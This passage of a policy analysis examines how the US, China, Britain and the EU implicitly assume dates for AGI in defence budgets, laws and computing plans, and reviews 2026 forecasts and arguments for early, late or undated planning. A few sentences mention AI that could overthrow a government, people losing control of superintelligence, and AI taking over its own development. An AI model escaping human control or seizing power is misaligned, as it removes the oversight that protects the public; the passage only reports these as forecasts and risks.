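The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The president's budget request for fiscal 2028 is due the next day. Members can share their findings with budget officials earlier, and the chief financial officer's presence on the committee should help. But the first request that officials can prepare after reading the finished report is the one for fiscal 2029, due in February 2028. The committee's authority expires before then, on 31 December 2027. Fiscal 2029 starts in October 2028, so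 if Buchanan is right, AGI could arrive before the Pentagon spends any of that year's money.

Section 1533 of the same act sets a longer timetable. It requires a Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and disband by 2030, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The team therefore has about two years to assess AI that the Pentagon already has, while the act allows just over one year for the report on AI that has not yet been built.

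### The fiscal 2027 act and budget

Congress had not finished the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by the start of December 2026. The House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defence spending bill together (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Republicans have little time to finish the act before Democrats, who won both chambers in November's elections, take over in January.

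Members of both parties want to add limits on selling AI chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bills under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. The value of a permanent ban depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is three years away, China may be unable to replace the missing chips in time. If it is twenty years away, the ban also gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market and two decades to catch up.

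The largest sum that depends on an AI timeline is in the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is more than the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money.

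Companies usually expect AI chips to stay useful for about five or six years, so a one-time purchase in 2027 would mainly serve the AI of the late 2020s and early 2030s. The administration has not said that it expects AGI in that period, and the Pentagon could use the machines for existing AI. But the purchase implies an assumption about timing, because officials who expected the important systems in 2040 would do better to buy most of the chips later.

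The money is also uncertain. It is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans will lose that majority in January. The Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it flexibility for large, one-time investments. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary spending bill, prioritising missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology, but doubts that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would fix the problems it lists. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that the Pentagon may have to spend the whole year on a continuing resolution, which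 generally keeps funding at the previous year's level and blocks new programmes.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a civilian programme that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one system for research. ExecutiveGov quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, comparing the call to scientists with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo missions, though the programme lacks the Manhattan Project's single goal. His department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7 per cent growth a year. This is a target for results, and laboratories could pursue it with the AI they already have.

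### "Super intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, describes today's most advanced systems as increasingly representing "a new era of Super Intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than the best humans at almost everything. Read literally, then, the order would be the boldest timing assumption any government has stated. Trump had begun promoting the term publicly a week earlier, which Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described at the time as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

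According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order applies the new name to exactly the technologies that existing law calls artificial intelligence. The name covers ordinary recommendation software as well as the newest models, so it does not indicate how capable a system is. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, an official who reads that a rival "has super intelligence" cannot tell whether the rival has passed a milestone or just uses ordinary software.

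Five days after the order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's post also gives him a seat on the Pentagon's steering committee, so he could carry its findings to the White House.

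The force is a coordinating body, not a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play. Counting from the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that members will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which implies a race of unspecified length.

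The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's work as coordinating prosecutions and civil cases, including those against foreign states that misuse American AI. The task force absorbed an AI task force that the department had created in January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecutors can do this work whether or not AGI is near, so despite its name, the task force involves no assumption about when AGI will arrive.

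### China's dates

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

The 2030 goal is a target for China's position relative to other countries, so China could meet it without building AGI if its companies led the world in useful AI products. Officials chose the year long before chatbots became popular, so it was not based on a judgement about how quickly those systems would improve.

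China states its timing for the use of AI more exactly than any Western government covered here. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" programme: use of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued guidance for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The guidance called for China to do basic research, increase computing power, carry out "AI Plus" across the economy and take the lead in AI's industrial uses. The national legislature approved the full plan in March 2026.

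Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is also planning for AGI. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in August 2025 that China was concentrating on applying existing AI while American companies focused on AGI. The AI Plus targets support their argument. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reply that Chinese institutes are pursuing AGI by several routes, including robots and brain-inspired research, and point to a large state-supported effort in Wuhan.

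Part of the dispute is about translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many subjects. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have more clearly named AGI as their aim, but that does not show that the state plans to pursue it.

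Some of the evidence that China is racing to develop AI is very weak. Beall recalled seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during his 2018 New Year's speech, and took it as a clear sign of the stakes. This is at most evidence that Xi's staff wanted to appear interested in AI.

Public documents suggest that Beijing is planning mainly for wide use of AI. They do not rule out a secret programme to build AGI, and the two aims need much of the same equipment, since a data centre that runs factory software can also train a larger model. A state-backed venture fund announced in March 2025 is meant to mobilise about 1 trillion yuan over twenty years for AI and other advanced technologies, which is useful whether AGI comes in 2030, 2045 or never. Beijing has published no target date for AGI, so an American planner who assumes that China is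 racing towards it is relying on an inference about China's companies and intentions.

### Britain's plans

Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 set out a vision of the country as a "leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035. Its main AI commitments concern systems that engineers can already build. The largest is a network linking sensors to weapons, which the Ministry of Defence plans to have working in 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion. None of these plans depends on AGI, so the review makes no assumption about when AGI will arrive.

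The reviewers did make an assumption about the pace of technology in general. They wanted the ministry to sign contracts for major platforms, such as ships, within two years, upgrades within one year, and commercial products, such as drones and software, within three months. They also wanted it to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on new technologies. The limits apply to signing contracts, not to delivery, so a warship would still take many years to build.

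Britain's plan for public computing has a measurable pace. In 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers, twentyfold by 2030. Over five years, that is growth of about 80 per cent a year:

20^(1/5) ≈ 1.82

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the most advanced models was multiplying by four to five each year. At four times a year, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, so the planned twentyfold increase in British researchers' computing power by 2030 would still leave them about fifty times further behind the leading companies. The plan makes sense if the government expects most academic work to need much smaller machines than the companies use, or expects the companies' growth to slow. The plan therefore implies an assumption about the pace of AI, but ministers have not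 explained which of these they had in mind.

Public finances have affected the plan at least as much as AI timelines. In August 2024 a new government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh because its predecessor had not set aside the money. Ten months later, it promised up to £750 million for one. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, was announced in September 2023 and fully operational in July 2025, so a government can get a supercomputer running in under two years when the money is available.

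In late 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, without predicting which would happen. In one, AI disappoints. In another, it disrupts the workforce, and in a third, companies deploy a system so generally capable that nobody can test all its uses. Ministers did not tell departments to budget for any of the five.

### The EU's next generation

In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission expected that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities", in a passage that Negele and colleagues quote. The Commission tied this stated assumption to a generation of models, whereas Ursula von der Leyen gave a year in her budget speech a month later.

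A model generation is a poor unit for planning because companies release new models several times a year and decide for themselves which ones get a new number. When one generation falls short of AGI, an official can make the same prediction about the next, so the expectation rolls forward as the Ten Year Rule did, but stays one generation away instead of ten years.

The plan's spending follows a much slower timetable. The Commission wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. If the next generation of AI models did match human abilities, most of this capacity would open several generations later.

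Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, possibly earlier, which would make the building programme less badly timed. They still consider the EU's strategies too slow and fragmented. Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so even if it tripled its capacity, its share would stay small if other regions also grew. They want the Commission's president to order a report on preparing for AGI before committing to particular measures.

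| Document or decision | Date or pace for AI | Timing assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | A race, with no date | Implied | Multi-year contracts and priority supplies, if Congress agrees |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Several time horizons | Absent | A committee, and a report by 31 January 2027 |
| Pentagon request for fiscal 2027 | Important uses within the life of the chips | Implied | $46 billion for AI infrastructure |
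| US order on "super intelligence", 2026 | The era has begun, but the term covers all AI | Stated, then emptied by the definition | Official vocabulary |
| China's AI Plus programme | Over 90 per cent use by 2030 | Stated for use, absent for AGI | Industrial policy |
| Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* | None for AGI | Absent | A targeting network due in 2027 |
| Britain's public computing plan | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | Implied | Supercomputers for researchers |
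| EU *AI Continent Action Plan* | The next generation of models | Stated, without a year | €20 billion for gigafactories |

### A fighter aircraft and the pace of AI

A government that leaves AGI out of its strategy must still choose what to build into weapons that will serve for decades. The Pentagon approved full development of the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, almost 14 years later. A fighter approved in 2026 would enter service in 2040 if it took as long.

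METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR estimated that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

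If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Over the F-35's 14 years it would double 42 times and grow more than four trillion times, which is useless as a forecast. METR already considers its results unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. The tasks are also mostly software work, so they do not show whether AI could fly a fighter. The comparison does show that the people who approve a fighter in 2026 cannot know even roughly what its computers will be able to do in 2040.

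Engineers can change some parts of the F-35 long after approval. Software is the easiest to change, although it still needs long safety testing. Engineers can also replace the main computer, and the Pentagon has been fitting a more powerful one in an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3. The Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft with the upgrade in July 2023 because the software was not ready, and resumed a year later with an incomplete version of the software. At a doubling time of four months, that delay alone covers three doublings.

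Cooling and electrical power are much harder to change. The F-35's electronics need far more cooling than its designers specified. GAO found that supplying that cooling makes the engine work beyond its design limits and wear out sooner, so the Pentagon decided in 2023 to upgrade the engine. More capable AI would probably need more computing power on board, and therefore even more cooling. The aircraft's shape, weapon bay size and internal space are close to permanent, as is the choice to build it around a pilot.

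Contracts, like hardware, can make a design hard to change. The Pentagon did not buy full rights to the F-35's technical data, so it depends on the manufacturer for many changes. American law now requires major new weapon programmes to use modular designs with published connections between the parts, so that a different company can supply a replacement. The US Air Force has gone further with its planned uncrewed fighters by choosing the AI software suppliers separately from the aircraft manufacturers, so that it can replace the software without replacing the aircraft.

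The Pentagon can update office computers much faster. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of giving staff the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, so an analyst could change models several times before a squadron receives one software update.

The designer of a new aircraft still has to decide how much spare power and cooling to include. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra capacity costs $2 million per aircraft if included now and $10 million if added later. Including it now is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20 per cent. The designer can decide this without knowing whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2045, because ordinary improvements in AI could also require the extra capacity.

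## Arguments for planning on early, late or unknown AI timelines

An aircraft designer can leave room for better computers without knowing when AGI will arrive, but it is harder to decide whether to train AI inspectors, build a secure data centre or redesign taxes on wages without some date in mind. The AGI forecasts available to governments in 2026 ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century.

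### The forecasts of 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the latest dates. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

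Metaculus asks two main questions about AGI. To count as "weakly general", an AI has to pass a conversational test of whether it seems human, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. For the "first general AI system", the conversational test is stricter and the AI must also control a robot that assembles a model car. In July 2026 the site's forecasters expected a weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

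The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. The group forecasts three milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
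- A "top-expert-dominating" AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the first milestone. The group made further forecasts in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

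Some individuals gave even shorter estimates that autumn. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He sees a one-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to an interviewer's summary quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

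| Forecast | Milestone | Method and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that matches humans at most economically useful cognitive work | Review of forecasts and of technical limits | 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Extrapolation from METR's task lengths | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Survey in April and May; assumes arrival before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
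| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | About 1,800 public forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | About 1,900 public forecasters | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, as given by Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Model using task lengths, coding speed and revenue; assumes development as fast as technically feasible | Even odds before 2029 |
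| Turner, reported by NDTV, October 2026 | Superintelligence | Personal judgement | Possibly within 12 to 18 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Several extrapolations; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | As above | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Personal judgement; assumes no slowing down | One-in-three chance within a year |

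Negele and colleagues drew on about 300 sources in English and compared existing forecasts rather than building their own forecasting model. They then asked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms made AGI implausible in the near term. They stopped collecting sources in November 2025, so their window does not account for progress in 2026.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

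The two Metaculus dates are just over four years apart. Most of that gap probably comes from the harder test, though the two groups of forecasters are also not identical.

An older survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. When asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two questions are nearly the same, but the answers differ by 69 years.

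Conditions also affect the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its years on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, and half of the 80 per cent falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The panel's unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so its date is earlier than it would be if it allowed for a pause.

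The largest gap in the table, between the institute and the AI Futures Project, reflects a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Definitions cannot explain it. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as hard to build as the institute's AGI. The two groups may disagree partly because the institute finished its survey six months before the evidence that persuaded the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

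### What changed in November

On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI for research caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Extra computing power did not explain the acceleration.

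Forecasters took notice because AI might speed up the research that produces better AI, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in several simple ways, and most of the results put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. But most of these methods start from figures about one company, some of which the company reported itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

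Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also updated strongly towards shorter timelines, and more moderately towards thinking that the feedback loop would run away once AI automated all AI research. By 19 November the revisions had reached the defence press, where Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive the next year. The next day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

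Some people who shortened their timelines still did not want to plan around 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline rather than a possibility.

METR's result warrants caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

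OpenAI's figures, published on 18 November, also point to a much smaller acceleration. OpenAI uses an internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the figures, OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent higher than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024, whereas METR found a doubling at Anthropic. The two companies may be progressing at different rates, but outsiders cannot check this without the missing data.

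### Forecasts that move faster than budgets

In June 2025 the British Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets up to March 2029. Two months earlier, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was 2028 for an "intelligence explosion", the runaway progress he expects once AI automates AI research. He had recently moved it from 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026 he had moved his forecast again, to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

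Then the forecasts moved earlier. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the METR report, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Both changes came in the first half of the British budget period.

Such shifts in forecasts are easy to misread. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the most likely year in an old forecast with the median in a new one. The two can differ considerably, because a forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely single year may still have a later median. The comparisons for the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher avoid this problem because each uses the same person's median for the same milestone.

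Larger groups can also change their forecasts quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Both surveys fell within a single British budget settlement, which ran from April 2022 to March 2025.

A department that followed these revisions could place an order years too early or too late. Suppose a ministry wanted a secure computing centre with a two-year lead time and always planned around the AI Futures Project's most recent date. In January 2026, that date was 2030, so the ministry could have waited until 2028 to order. In November 2026, the date was 2027, so the ministry should have ordered in 2025.

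### The case for assuming early arrival

One reason to plan on early AI timelines is that much of what a government would need takes years to prepare. Another is that it might lose a great deal by being unready. Both arguments also apply to war. A third argument, specific to AI, is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated recent progress.

Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline in his group, yet his August forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that METR's figures implied for November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Based on recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) also suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates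 progress.

Older models were wrong in a similar way because they underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. According to a review quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's forecasting models were roughly right about how much companies would spend on computing and how far the price of computing would fall. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, 30 per cent annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while 200 per cent multiplies it by 243.

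However, a forecaster who knows that her predicted dates tend to be too late should move them earlier immediately. Her past errors justify planning for an earlier date than she gives only if she has not yet corrected for them, and the AI Futures Project has just made a large correction. The group has also erred in the other direction. In August, it estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

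Critics also point to the developers' commercial interest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that the company was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a statement can attract investors and staff whether or not OpenAI meets the target. But commercial interest poorly explains some of the warnings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving". He also warned that people could lose control of it, and wanted the whole industry to change course.

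A second objection to planning on early timelines is that governments that expect AGI soon may race to build it. That expectation does not have to lead to a race. Lifland and colleagues, working from a 2027 date, conclude that companies should pause or slow down, ideally under an international agreement. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also thought AGI was fairly close, but wanted Congress to fund a race. The danger is greatest if rival governments both plan on early AGI and each assumes the other will not slow down.

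Planning on early dates can also take attention from existing problems. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes sceptics who think that talk of doomsday distracts from AI's immediate effects and could produce rules that favour the largest companies. Lovely writes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that researchers known as AI ethicists mostly support regulation but think people exaggerate the pace of progress. Their objection is strongest when early-AGI projects compete for money with work such as checking software that decides benefit claims. Some spending serves both purposes, because an inspector who can test a benefits system has some of the skills needed to test a more capable one.

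One practical advantage of assuming an early date is that planners soon find out if they are wrong. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes treating that prediction as failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do any of several things, such as automating the vast majority of remote white-collar work. A government that assumes AGI will not come before 2050 has no comparable date for checking its assumption, and would find out it was too pessimistic only if AGI arrived sooner.

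### The case for assuming late arrival or slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and the last is often the slowest.

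One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in an independent check. In settings like this, where mistakes can kill, organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly even if the technology improves quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be important, but they think governments will have time to respond to its effects and should not adopt drastic policies on the assumption that superintelligence is near.

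In early 2026, when forecasters were pushing back their AI timelines, the AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray thought people were beginning to notice how unevenly AI performs and how much real-world inertia would delay wider change. His view is reported in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article.

This view has some support among researchers. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the question concerned existing methods and researchers may find better ones.

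The most recent evidence for slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that standard tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. In OpenAI's data, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparably detailed figures, so his conclusion may not hold for Anthropic, the company where METR found the greatest acceleration.

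The same OpenAI figures are evidence against a long wait for transformative AI. According to the iXBT report's summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a model's training but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the trend may not reflect ability alone.

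In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months to keep access to the agents, even though the agents often fail. Yet most of the main ideas behind the company's newest models came from people. If human ideas remain the bottleneck, faster coding may not bring AGI much closer.

Slow adoption also does not protect against every risk. If a company builds dangerously capable AI in 2027, hospitals and law firms may take twenty years to adopt it, but a foreign intelligence service could steal it the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more useful to a finance ministry estimating tax revenue than to a security agency deciding how well to guard a laboratory. They would reply that intelligence alone does not give an AI system power over the world, and that people can limit what the system is allowed to do.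 Governments still need time to put those limits in place.

### The case for assuming no date

Estimates span more than twenty years, so some planners may prefer not to assume a date. This avoids tying departments to a date that could be wrong within months, and it gives companies less reason to lobby for one that suits them. Many decisions also don't need a date, because they would be the same under any of the forecasts.

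Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails, with no fallback, when the crucial events come later. This test is sensible but demanding, because a department with limited money has to decide how much to spend on each possibility.

Exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggest that people assume their own AI timeline when there is no agreed one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants discussed options their staffs had prepared and recommended a course of action to the US president, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser.

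In the first turn, participants learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to try to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for direct government support after its AI passed a performance threshold that the company considered AGI. Participants had to judge whether each technical claim was credible before they could decide what to do.

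Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they understood AGI to mean. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have cut short the government's usual procedures. Some were willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

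Besides timelines, participants disagreed about which risks mattered most. Those who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many also wanted the US government to be able to assess AI progress for itself, at home and abroad.

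Six runs of a role-playing exercise cannot show how real officials would act in a crisis. RAND also gave everyone the same scenario, without varying the deadline between groups, so the results do not show how much a change of one or five years would alter a recommendation. The scenario described a 12-month programme, which was bound to make participants think about time. Still, participants given the same facts disagreed about how long they had, and their views on this influenced their advice.

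A simple budget choice has the same problem. Suppose, using invented values, that a ministry can afford only one of two projects. An emergency AI team would be ready in one year and would be worth 1 unit whenever AGI arrived. A national testing laboratory would take six years and be worth 2 units, but only if AGI arrived after it opened. If p is the chance that AGI arrives within six years but not in the first, and nobody expects it in the first year, the laboratory is the better choice when:

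2 × (1 − p) > 1

This is true only if p is below 50 per cent. An official who chooses the laboratory on these figures is acting as if early arrival is less likely than not, even if the plan contains no date. Leaving the date out hides that judgement from anyone who might question it.

### What carries over from the Ten Year Rule

A rolling assumption about AI timelines would be dangerous for the same reason as the British one about major war. The 1928 safeguards would also be useful, especially if ministers added a list of events that would force a review, which the British version lacked.

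A rolling assumption is harder to justify for AI than for war. The risk of war may be about the same after a peaceful year as before it. But AI progress accumulates, because engineers can build on what they learned the year before. If AGI is possible, a year of progress without it will usually bring it closer.

War also involves an adversary, so British officials in 1934 could count German aircraft and assess Germany's intentions. AI progress comes mostly from companies competing for customers, and it can cause harm that none of them wants. Planning for a threat by a set date may suit a government that fears a rival will build AGI first, because it then has an adversary. If it fears mass unemployment or a loss of control, there may be nobody to deter. A well-funded retraining programme also does nothing to delay AGI, whereas a stronger army can make war less likely.

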